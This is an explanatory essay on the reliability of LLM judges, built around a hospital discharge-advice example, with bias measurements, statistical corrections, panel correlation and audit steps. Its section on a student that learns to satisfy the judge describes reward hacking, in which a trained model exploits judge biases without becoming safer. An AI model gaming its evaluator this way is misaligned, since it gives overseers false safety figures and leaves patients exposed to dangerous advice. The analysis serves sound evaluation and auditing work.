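Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge in the study, but it also had the strongest position bias. A judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time, so a developer who reports only a judge's consistency has not shown that its verdicts are right. The researchers switched off or limited the models' reasoning where they could, so the same judges might do better with full reasoning.

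The wide gap between percent agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, described earlier, is partly due to ties. Percent agreement left out comparisons that people had called a tie, while kappa included them. If chance agreement is about one third, as the paper assumes, the best judge's kappa of 0.51 corresponds to agreement on about 67% of all comparisons, compared with the reported 85%. About half the gap therefore comes from ties rather than from kappa's correction for chance. The average gap between the two measures was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. A good result on one benchmark was also a poor guide to results on another. For example, Llama 3.3 ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.

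Position bias can be much larger than in this study. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, 55.4% of verdicts changed when the order was reversed. Random guessing would change only half of all verdicts, so the order must have systematically influenced the judges. Counting changed verdicts as ties removes the effect of position but also discards any real preference the judge had in those pairs.

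The usual test for length bias checks whether the judge tends to choose the longer answer. All 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* had a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict, far lower than older studies found. This result comes from one prompt for comparing two general chatbot answers, so it might not hold for a judge that reads one page of discharge advice at a time. A longer page may also deserve a better score because it contains more warnings. A hospital can test the effect of length directly by adding harmless repetition to some acceptable and some dangerous drafts and checking whether the verdicts change.

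### Judges that accept too much

A judge can also be biased towards positive verdicts. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. Each model then judged whether the feedback from all 14 was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy did not show this weakness, because a judge with exactly those two rates would be right 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that accepted everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also wrongly rejected about one in six valid items.

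By this standard, the hospital's hypothetical judge, which catches 75% of dangerous drafts, is very good. A judge that passed 96% of acceptable drafts and caught only 25% of dangerous ones would let through 600 of the 800 dangerous drafts, so the dangerous share would fall only from 8% to 6.4%. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier and judged feedback on code. Newer judges may do better on medical text, but a hospital shouldn't assume so without testing.

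Majority voting did not solve the problem, because it reinforces the most common verdict, and most verdicts on invalid items were wrong. If each of 14 judges independently caught 25% of invalid items, at least half of them would flag a given invalid item only about 4% of the time. The judges' errors also overlapped. Independent judges would all miss a given invalid item about 2% of the time, but in the study more than a quarter of the invalid items were missed by all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught them.

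Jain and colleagues tried two alternatives. The first, a minority veto, rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. The second, a regression, uses human labels to estimate each judge's two error rates, then corrects the overall result. The table shows the largest error in estimating what share of a model's feedback was valid.

| Method | Largest error, percentage points |
|---|---|
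| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 |
| Minority veto, after the same repairs | 2.8 |
| Regression, with human labels for five other models | 1.2 |

Much of the majority vote's error came from judges that failed to give a usable verdict, which happened for 9.7% of items. The researchers chose the threshold of four using the same human labels they tested it on, so the result may slightly overstate how well the veto works.

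The veto is also much better at estimating how many items are invalid than at identifying which ones. It caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback and rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. With 7.5% of items invalid, it would wrongly accept about 5% of all items and wrongly reject about 4%. These errors nearly cancel out in the total, but both still affect a student trained on the accepted items. The regression has the same limitation, since it corrects a pass rate without showing which drafts are dangerous.

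### Estimating several biases at once

Biases can be hard to separate. A related student may write longer drafts, so a judge that seems to favour its relative may just favour length. The UK AI Security Institute has developed a regression framework for this problem, which Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, explain. It treats each score as the sum of several influences and estimates them together. A version for the hospital could be

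$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_1 J + \beta_2 R + \beta_3 JR + \beta_4 \ell + \beta_5 J\ell$$

$J$ is 1 if the judge gave the score and 0 if a clinician did. $R$ is 1 if a student related to the judge wrote the draft and 0 if an unrelated student did. $\ell$ is the draft's length minus the unrelated student's average, in hundreds of words. $\phi$ is a position on a continuous scale, and the model also estimates the cut-offs that turn it into grades from 1 to 5.

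The coefficient $\beta_1$ measures how lenient the judge is in general, $\beta_3$ how much it favours the student related to it, and $\beta_5$ how much more it rewards length than clinicians do. The other terms capture how clinicians rate the two students and longer drafts.

Suppose the average grades are as follows, and treat $\phi$ as the grade itself for simplicity:

| | Unrelated student | Related student |
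|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Judge | 3.9 | 4.3 |

The judge overscores the unrelated student by 0.3 points and the student related to it by 0.9, which reverses their order. The 0.6-point difference may be only partly favouritism. If the related student's drafts are 100 words longer on average, and the judge gives 0.2 points more than clinicians do for every 100 words, length explains 0.2 points of the difference and the remaining 0.4 is $\beta_3$.

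The framework also gives a range of uncertainty for each estimate and can show why raters disagree. In one example from Dubois and colleagues, the measured agreement between human and model graders was negative. It rose substantially after they adjusted for each grader's average leniency, so the graders had mostly disagreed about how generous to be. A hospital could correct for differences in average leniency, but not for a judge's erratic scores.

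All the examples, including those in the later version, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use simulated data, so they show how to use the method but don't measure how large these biases are in real judges. The model can only estimate biases included in its equation, so it would miss the judge's bias toward reassuring language unless the hospital had added a term for it. It also needs clinicians' scores, because with only the scores of two judges it could show that they rate a student differently but not which one is right.

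### Panels of judges from different families

A common remedy is to combine judges from several companies, in the hope that their biases will cancel out. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine judges from seven model families. In one task, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people.

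Kohli calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\varphi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. On the main dataset $\bar\varphi$ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

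Choosing judges from different families did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. The average correlation was 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them, and the highest was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the judges to reason first made their errors more alike. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models' errors also become more similar as they become more capable.

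Many of Kohli's sentences were ambiguous, so some shared "errors" may have been reasonable minority readings. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

The best single judge did about as well as the panel on the first dataset (71.8% against 72.0%) and better on the other two, but a developer needs human labels to know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first dataset, so the panel did better than a randomly picked judge would on average. This fits an earlier study by Verga and colleagues, in which panels of smaller, varied models did better than single large judges. According to Kohli, that study compared panels with the average judge rather than the best one.

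Panels have also worked well on specific tasks. In *SecRespond* (2026), three judge models graded how AI agents responded to cyberattacks. Their scores closely matched a human expert's (weighted kappa 0.94), and none noticeably favoured models from its own family. The judges had detailed criteria for each step, which probably made their grading less subjective.

A panel can help most where judges differ in leniency. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark answers to difficult questions, with the correct answers supplied. The models were right 96.5% of the time on average, but the share of their errors that came from accepting wrong answers differed by up to 56 percentage points between models. A strict judge and a lenient one could therefore partly offset each other. The 96.5% figure is a poor measure of shared errors, because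 the researchers treated the judges' own verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed.

Awuni and colleagues found that changing which judges were on a panel changed 18.5% of the outcomes, compared with a panel balanced between model families. A hospital should therefore leave out any judge related to the teacher or the student, as Chaganti did in the comparison of three teachers.

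The hospital should also measure how often the remaining judges miss the same dangerous drafts. If two judges each miss 25% of the 800, they would both miss about 50 if their errors were independent, but nearly 110 if their errors had a correlation of 0.39. Drafts on which the judges disagree are good candidates for clinician review. Clinicians also need to read a random sample of the drafts that every judge passed, because the judges won't disagree about dangerous drafts they all miss.

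## Correcting scores for the judge's errors

The judge in the running example passes 89.4% of the 10,000 drafts, although clinicians would accept 92%. If the hospital has measured how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate the clinicians' rate from the judge's. This gives an estimate of how many drafts are dangerous, but it doesn't identify which drafts they are.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

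A judge passes some acceptable drafts correctly and some dangerous drafts by mistake. By the law of total probability, its pass rate $p$ is the sum of the two:

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Here $\theta$ is the true share of acceptable drafts, $q_1$ is the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. In the example, 0.92 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.894. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

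The hospital's figures give (0.894 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.644 / 0.70 = 92%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the screening test is imperfect.

The raw pass rate is too low here because the judge wrongly rejects 460 acceptable drafts and passes only 200 dangerous ones. For this judge, the two kinds of error cancel out when 83.3% of drafts are acceptable, and below that the raw pass rate is too high. If only 60% were acceptable, for example, the judge would pass 67%. Raw scores therefore understate the differences between students. A student that improved from 92% to 96% acceptable drafts would raise its pass rate by only 2.8 points.

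### How uncertain the corrected figure is

The hospital has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected figure as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

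The judge scores $n$ drafts, and the calibration set contains $m_0$ dangerous drafts and $m_1$ acceptable ones. The three terms in the numerator are the uncertainties in the pass rate, the specificity and the sensitivity.

Suppose the judge scores all 10,000 drafts and the calibration set has 50 dangerous and 150 acceptable drafts. The three terms are 0.000009, 0.000024 and 0.000268, which add up to 0.000301. Dividing by 0.70² gives 0.000615, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.0248. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 92% ± 4.9 points for acceptable drafts, so the share of dangerous drafts could be from about 3% to 13%. For small samples, Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which moves the interval for acceptable drafts to between 87.5% and 97.9%.

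Having the judge score more drafts would hardly help, because the pass rate contributes only 3% of the numerator. The denominator matters a lot. It is the square of Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, and as it approaches 0, the interval becomes too wide to be useful.

Lee and colleagues simulated 10,000 evaluations with 200 calibration labels, and their interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. An interval that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained it, except at a few values where the errors cancelled out.

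### Where to spend the labels

In the example, sensitivity contributes 89% of the numerator. Most drafts are acceptable, so a small error in the judge's false-alarm rate affects many of them. An error of one point in the hospital's estimate of sensitivity moves the corrected figure by about 1.3 points (0.92 / 0.70), while the same error in specificity moves it by about 0.1 points (0.08 / 0.70).

Adding 600 acceptable drafts to the calibration set, for a total of 750, would narrow the interval from ± 4.9 to ± 2.6 points. Adding 600 dangerous drafts instead would narrow it only to ± 4.7.

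Lee and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for dividing a fixed number of labels:

1. Label a small pilot set, such as ten dangerous and ten acceptable drafts, and estimate both error rates from it.
2. Divide the judge's rate of missed dangers by its rate of false alarms to get the error ratio, $\kappa$.
3. Choose the two totals so that $m_0 \approx (1/p - 1)\sqrt{\kappa}\; m_1$, counting the pilot drafts towards them.

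If the pilot happened to match the judge's true error rates, $\kappa$ would be 0.25 / 0.05 = 5, and 200 labels would cover about 42 dangerous and 158 acceptable drafts. This would give ± 4.8 points, compared with ± 5.8 for an equal split.

The algorithm minimises uncertainty about the overall rate, which may not be what the hospital most needs to know. The specificity estimate is based on 42 dangerous drafts, so it is uncertain by about 13 points either way. That is a lot for a hospital that also uses the judge as a filter.

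The algorithm also assumes that the hospital can choose drafts by their true label, but the hospital doesn't know a draft's label until a clinician has read it. If 8% of drafts are dangerous, clinicians would have to read about 625 random drafts to find 50 dangerous ones. Counting the dangerous drafts among those 625 would give the true rate to within 2.1 percentage points, without using the judge.

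### When the judge adds nothing

Lee and colleagues compare the two uses of a fixed number of human labels directly. Even if the judge scores an unlimited number of drafts, the corrected figure has the lower variance only if (for large calibration sets)

$$\theta(1-\theta) \ge \frac{(1-\theta)\,q_0(1-q_0) + \theta\, q_1(1-q_1)}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

In the discharge example, the left side is 0.074 and the right side is 0.120, so the hospital should ignore the judge and count. With 200 random drafts, counting has a margin of error of ± 3.8 points, compared with ± 4.9 for the Rogan–Gladen correction. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and below 85.4%, the correction is less precise than counting at every value of $\theta$.

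Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

The correction can make a ranking worse when the calibration set is too small. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots 100 times, each time using a random 10% of the comparisons for calibration. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never produced the same order as the human votes, while the corrected scores did so 37 times. But with GPT-4.1, the raw scores matched the human order 86 times and the corrected scores only 46, because the small calibration set added more noise than the correction removed bias. When the calibration share rose to 40%, the corrected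 scores matched 75 times and the raw scores 61.

### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity. It measures how far the judge's pass rate differs from the clinicians' on a random sample, then subtracts this difference from the judge's pass rate on everything else:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p_{\text{test}} - (\hat p_{\text{cal}} - \bar Y_{\text{cal}})$$

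Let $\hat p_{\text{cal}}$ be the judge's pass rate on a random sample of drafts, $\hat p_{\text{test}}$ its pass rate on the remaining drafts, and $\bar Y_{\text{cal}}$ the share of the sample that clinicians accept. Suppose clinicians accept 184 of 200 sampled drafts (92%). The judge wrongly rejects nine of those 184 and wrongly passes four dangerous drafts, so it passes 179 (89.5%). Its pass rate on the sample is therefore 2.5 points too low. If it passes 89.4% of the remaining drafts, the corrected figure is 89.4 + 2.5 = 91.9%.

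A refined version, PPI++, starts from the clinicians' own count and uses the judge only to adjust it:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar Y_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{cal}})$$

If the sample contains unusually good drafts, the judge will probably pass more of them than usual, and the formula then lowers the estimate. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how informative the judge is. It is about 0.53 for the hospital's judge and close to zero for a useless one, which leaves only the clinicians' count.

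Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction for every imperfect judge that does better than guessing. They also prove that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, no standard method has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best $\lambda$. Their formulas give these results for the discharge example:

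| Method | 95% interval with 200 random labels | Random labels needed for ± 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ± 4.9 points | about 1,400 |
| Clinicians' count alone | ± 3.8 points | about 710 |
| PPI | ± 3.6 points | about 690 |
| PPI++ | ± 3.0 points | about 450 |

With PPI++, the judge is worth about 120 extra human labels, a useful saving but far from a replacement for clinicians.

A weaker judge improves the estimate less. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on three pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena, with 414 to 494 comparisons per pair, a tenth of them labelled by humans. The two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had J values of only 0.14 to 0.46. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++. The 40 to 50 human labels alone would have given intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so adding these judges did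 not make the estimates more precise.

### When the share of dangerous outputs changes

Unlike Rogan–Gladen, PPI assumes the judge's average error is the same on the calibration drafts and the new ones, but this average depends on how many drafts are dangerous. Suppose the hospital calibrates on the teacher's drafts, 8% of which are dangerous, and reuses the labels for a student whose drafts are dangerous 20% of the time. The judge still catches 75% of dangerous drafts and passes 95% of acceptable ones, so it passes 81% of the student's drafts.

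| Method | Estimated share of dangerous drafts (true share 20%) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 20.0% |
| PPI | 16.4% |
| PPI++ | 12.5% |

PPI++ does worst because it relies most on the old labels. Rogan–Gladen gets the right answer because it uses only how the judge behaves on each kind of draft, which hasn't changed. In Lee and colleagues' simulations of five methods, too, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased when the share of correct answers differed between the calibration and test sets. Chen and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

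The two papers therefore recommend different methods for different situations. If clinicians can label a fresh random sample of each student's drafts, the sample's mix of safe and dangerous drafts will differ from the student's overall mix only by chance, and PPI++ is the better choice. If the hospital has only an old calibration set, or one with extra dangerous drafts, it needs Rogan–Gladen and has to assume that the judge's error rates still hold.

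### When the judge's error rates change

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that assumption with two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The models answered multiple-choice biology questions, and a judge, Mistral Large, marked their answers without the answer key. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
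|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using the same error rates for both models made an already wrong result much worse, and the resulting interval was far from the true value. PPI++ got the direction right but tripled the lead, and its interval also excluded the true value.

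Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a clear sign that a shared correction could mislead, but the correction can also mislead when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was not statistically significant and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

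A check that takes less work is to label a small sample from each new model and test whether the old calibration is right on average. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried this in *Causal Judge Evaluation* on five versions of a chatbot, with GPT-5 in place of human raters. The original version's calibration passed for three of the others and failed for the fourth, which they had deliberately made unhelpful and whose quality the calibration greatly overestimated. The check tests only the average error, which could stay the same if the drafts were better and the judge overlooked more dangers but raised fewer false alarms. The check would then miss the change in the judge.

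The judge's error rates can also differ between groups of one model's outputs. For the rare condition described earlier, the judge passes 175 of 200 drafts and catches only 30% of the dangerous ones. If the hospital corrects this group's score using the overall specificity of 75%, it estimates that 10.7% of the drafts are dangerous, when 30% are. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for each group, correcting each group's score and then averaging. That gives the right answer here, but the hospital would need enough labelled dangerous drafts for every group.

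### A student that learns to satisfy the judge

Training a model against a judge can change the judge's error rates. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Training can raise the score by exploiting the biases while true quality stays the same or falls.

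Suppose the hospital rewards its student whenever the judge passes a draft. The student learns a calm, thorough style that the judge tends to pass, but it makes just as many dangerous errors as before. The judge now catches only 40% of them, but the hospital still uses the old figure of 75%.

| | Before training | After training | After training, with fewer false alarms too |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of dangerous drafts | 8% | 8% | 8% |
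| Judge's actual specificity | 75% | 40% | 40% |
| Judge's actual sensitivity | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| Judge's pass rate | 89.4% | 92.2% | 95.0% |
| Dangerous share after correction with the old rates | 8% | 4% | 0.1% |

In the second column, the hospital would report that training had halved the danger, even though nothing had changed. In the third, the new style also leads the judge to reject fewer acceptable drafts, and the danger seems to have almost disappeared. The correction increases the error here, because it turns a 2.8-point rise in the pass rate into an apparent 4-point improvement.

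Filtering and preference leakage can also be causes, along with reinforcement learning. When a judge filters the drafts used to train a student, the dangerous drafts that remain are mainly the kinds the judge misses. Preference leakage can make a related judge score the student more leniently.

The hospital therefore needs new labels on the trained student's own drafts after every round of training that involved the judge. If clinicians read 375 random drafts, they should find about 30 that are dangerous, which is enough to distinguish a specificity of 40% from the 75% measured earlier. A corrected share of acceptable drafts above 100% is also a sign that the old rates may no longer hold. With this judge, the corrected share exceeds 100% whenever the pass rate exceeds 95%.

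### Very rare harms

Correction cannot practically measure a very rare harm. Suppose one draft in 1,000 would kill a patient. The judge would pass 94.93% of drafts, compared with 95% if there were no such drafts. To detect that difference, the hospital would have to know the judge's sensitivity to within 0.07 percentage points. Estimating it that precisely would take about 370,000 labelled acceptable drafts, far more than direct review requires.

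If a harm occurs at a rate $r$, the probability of finding none in $n$ independent, randomly chosen cases is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if clinicians read 300 drafts and find no lethal errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000, they would need to read about 3,000 drafts without finding a lethal error, which would take 250 hours at five minutes per draft. If they find one in $n$ drafts, the upper limit on the rate rises from about 3/$n$ to about 4.7/$n$.

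Public safety tests are usually smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to tests of harmful requests and finds that a clean result on 520 prompts rules out only failure rates above 0.57%. For the largest test it reviews, which has 2,100 prompts, the limit is 0.14%. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), two models had no failures in 100,000 runs on some types of question. That limits their failure rate on those types to about 0.003%, but proving 99.999% reliability would take 300,000 clean runs.

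The rule also assumes that the reviewers catch every harm in the drafts they review. If clinicians overlook one lethal error in ten, the limit becomes 3.3/$n$. The limit applies only to cases like the ones sampled, so 3,000 clean drafts about routine operations are weak evidence about drafts on a rare condition.

A judge can reduce how much clinicians have to read if the hospital uses it to choose drafts for review. With lethal errors this rare, it would reject about 500 of 10,000 drafts. If the judge catches 75% of lethal errors and clinicians find none in the rejected drafts, the upper limit on the rate of lethal errors would be about 0.04%. The hospital can't verify the 75% figure for a harm it has almost never seen, and the judge might miss every case of one particular kind. Clinicians therefore still need to read a random sample of the drafts the judge passes, and the rule of three applies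 to that sample too.

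## Auditing the whole pipeline

An audit connects the separate checks on the teacher, filter, student and judge described in earlier sections. For any draft the student learned from, an auditor should be able to find out which model wrote it, whether the developer was allowed to train on it, and why the filter passed it.

### A safety classifier with a published recipe

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) provides a well-documented example of distilling small models to decide whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. The researchers had a larger model label about 97,000 prompts, then trained several student models that run on an ordinary CPU.

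Their data came from 24 public datasets. Fifteen allow commercial use (75,112 prompts), four have non-commercial or similarly restrictive licences (22,332 prompts), and five are test benchmarks (6,802 prompts). They recorded each prompt's source and licence, so a developer can leave the restricted data out of a product. These records can reveal a dataset that the developer has no right to use, but a dataset with a permissive licence may still contain text from a commercial model whose provider restricts training on that text.

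The researchers chose the teacher by testing candidates. Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety model from Meta, had the highest average F1 score across seven categories of harm (0.517) and the fewest false alarms on harmless prompts (6.8%). It also labelled self-harm and private information, which the 1-billion-parameter version mostly missed. Such a test can reveal that a teacher never uses a category its students need to learn. The researchers used the same benchmark for the final results, but there the teacher's false-alarm rate is 4.8%, and they don't explain the difference. An auditor would need the exact settings of both runs to find the cause.

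The teacher made two noticeable kinds of labeling error. It often missed the private information in a set of 1,711 synthetic records, all of which contained some, and it labeled some deliberately harmful requests as safe. The researchers corrected these labels and dropped 90 prompts they could not resolve. They kept the teacher's original labels, so an auditor can see every correction.

Test questions in the training data would inflate the scores, so software compared standardised versions of all the prompts and deleted any training prompt that matched a test prompt. An optional second search looks for close matches, but heavily reworded prompts could still get through.

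The final gold set has 6,361 prompts. The labels for the harmful ones come from the benchmarks' categories, not from the teacher. The benchmarks contain no harmless prompts, so a model that blocked everything would score perfectly on them. The researchers therefore added 600 harmless prompts, many of which resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Average F1, main benchmark |
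|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B (teacher) | 73.6% | 4.8% | 0.556 |
| Qwen2.5 student, 0.5B | 70.8% | 3.8% | 0.503 |
| DistilBERT student, 66M | 77.1% | 10.3% | 0.500 |
| Simple model based on word frequencies | not reported | 25.2% | 0.529 |

The word-frequency model had the highest score of any student on the main benchmark, but it blocked a quarter of the 600 harmless prompts. Without the test on harmless prompts, it would have looked like the best student.

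The Qwen student raised 23 false alarms on harmless prompts and the teacher raised 29, a difference that could be due to chance. The student's figures in the table come from its uncompressed version. Compression lowered its average F1 from 0.503 to 0.467, so a developer would need to repeat the other tests on the compressed model before releasing it.

Harmful advice, the category that includes medical advice, had some of the worst results, with the models recognising only about 14% of it across the whole benchmark. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the category's definition, since models of very different sizes failed in the same way. But all the students learned from one teacher's labels, so they could also have inherited the failure. Having clinicians label a sample of the training data would help separate the two explanations.

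The researchers concede that students inherit the teacher's blind spots, and say they corrected only the two they could see. All the data is in English, and they could not test teachers larger than 8 billion parameters. After converting the benchmarks' categories to their own seven, they never checked whether people would agree with the resulting gold labels. They argue that any labelling errors would affect all models alike and leave their order unchanged. That isn't guaranteed, because a wrong label favours any model that makes the same mistake.

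They also conclude that leaving out the restricted data barely hurts performance. Adding it changed one small student's average F1 by only 0.005 and raised its false alarms from 16.7% to 19.3%. However, the same type of student scored 0.422 in this experiment and 0.451 in the main results, so differences between runs may be larger than the effect of the restricted data.

### Why agreement with the teacher is not correctness

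In *Distillation by Prompt*, a study of loan applications, Pawelek wanted a local model to score bank statements from 0 to 10 and used a commercial teacher model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the standard. Pawelek changed the student's instructions instead of its parameters, looking for cases where the two models disagreed and adding a checklist of things the student seemed to miss, such as gambling or loans from several lenders.

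A student's agreement with its teacher can improve without its judgement improving. Like the lenient judge described earlier, a student can rank applications as the teacher does but score each one the same few points too high. Subtracting those points from every score would produce perfect agreement and leave the ranking unchanged.

Pawelek therefore also compared the scores with what happened to 140 real applications, 37 of which had passed human review and received funding. The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC):

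$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

Here $s^+$ is the score of a randomly chosen funded application, and $s^-$ is the score of a randomly chosen unfunded one. An AUC of 1 means every funded application scored higher than every unfunded one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Same score as teacher | Within 2 points of teacher | AUC against underwriting outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
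| Student, original instructions | 25% | 74% | 0.743 |
| Student, with checklist | 50% | 91% | 0.708 |
| Teacher | – | – | 0.742 |

The checklist doubled the student's exact agreement with the teacher but did not improve its predictions of the outcomes, which were already as good as the teacher's. Those predictions appeared to get worse, but the decline could be chance, since the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.102 to +0.033. Closer agreement is still useful if a company has set its approval threshold for the teacher's scores.

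Underwriting outcomes are also an imperfect standard. The underwriters had credit scores and employment checks that the models did not, and some unfunded applicants had dropped out rather than been rejected. Nobody can know whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The teacher had also scored these applications in the live system, so its scores may have influenced some of the decisions.

The study also found an error in the models' instructions, which included a rule against penalising bounced payments or negative balances. The rule was there because neither sign predicted losses on its own, but it was too broad, since such signs may matter in combination. Sonnet 4.6 had been ignoring the rule, while two newer models followed it and rarely gave the most severe warnings. The error went unnoticed for months because the company had compared models only with one another.

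A hospital would make the same mistake if it gave its teacher, judge and student models the same outdated list of doses and checked their answers only against each other.

### The audit in order

Before the audit begins, the hospital should set its limits and decide who can stop a release. The table lists the steps in order, because a failure at an early step can make the later ones pointless.

| Step | Record to keep | Finding that should stop release |
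|---|---|---|
| 1. Permission and provenance | Source and licence of all data, and the provider's terms on the day of collection | Data of unknown origin, or data the hospital may not use for this purpose |
| 2. Teacher version and prompts | Exact model version, instructions, sampling settings and unedited outputs | Drafts that nobody can trace to a particular version and prompt |
| 3. Filters | Every removed draft, the reason, and totals for each patient group | A group with too few drafts left, or unexplained losses |
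| 4. Blind human sample | Ratings of accepted and rejected drafts, with reasons and the sampling method | More dangerous errors among accepted drafts than the limit allows, overall or in any group |
| 5. Related models | Developer, base model and known training sources of the teacher, student and judge | Safety evidence that depends on a judge related to the teacher or student |
| 6. Student against the gold set | Every answer from the final compressed student, with clinicians' grades | A rate of dangerous errors that could plausibly exceed the limit, or gold cases in the training data |
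| 7. Monitoring after release | Model version, inputs, outputs, clinicians' corrections and incidents | No regular review, or no tested way to withdraw the model |

An auditor can test the first three steps by picking 30 training drafts at random and tracing each one back to its source. This requires the hospital to keep the teacher's original outputs, because the teacher may not produce the same draft from the same prompt again, and its provider may retire it.

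The number of drafts removed from each group can look normal even when the filter has failed. In the running example, the judge removes 25 of the 200 drafts on a rare condition (12.5%) and 10.6% of the others. Yet 24% of the remaining drafts on the rare condition are dangerous, compared with 1.8% of the other remaining drafts. Clinicians therefore need to read a sample from each group.

The records should also include drafts that never reached the filter. In the loan study, an early version of the system cut off many of the model's replies about long bank statements, and those cases dropped out of the results. After the company fixed this, the AUC fell from 0.726 to 0.644, because the earlier figure had left out many of the hardest cases. A hospital whose teacher model often fails on long patient records could overestimate how well its pipeline works in the same way.

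For the fourth step, the hospital should mix accepted and rejected drafts and hide the judge's verdicts from the clinicians reviewing them. Suppose the hospital allows at most 1% of accepted drafts to be dangerous, and clinicians find 20 dangerous drafts in a random sample of 900 accepted ones. The estimated rate is 2.2%, with a 95% interval from 1.4% to 3.4%, so the hospital should stop and repair the training set. The rejected drafts show whether the judge is discarding good advice for particular patients.

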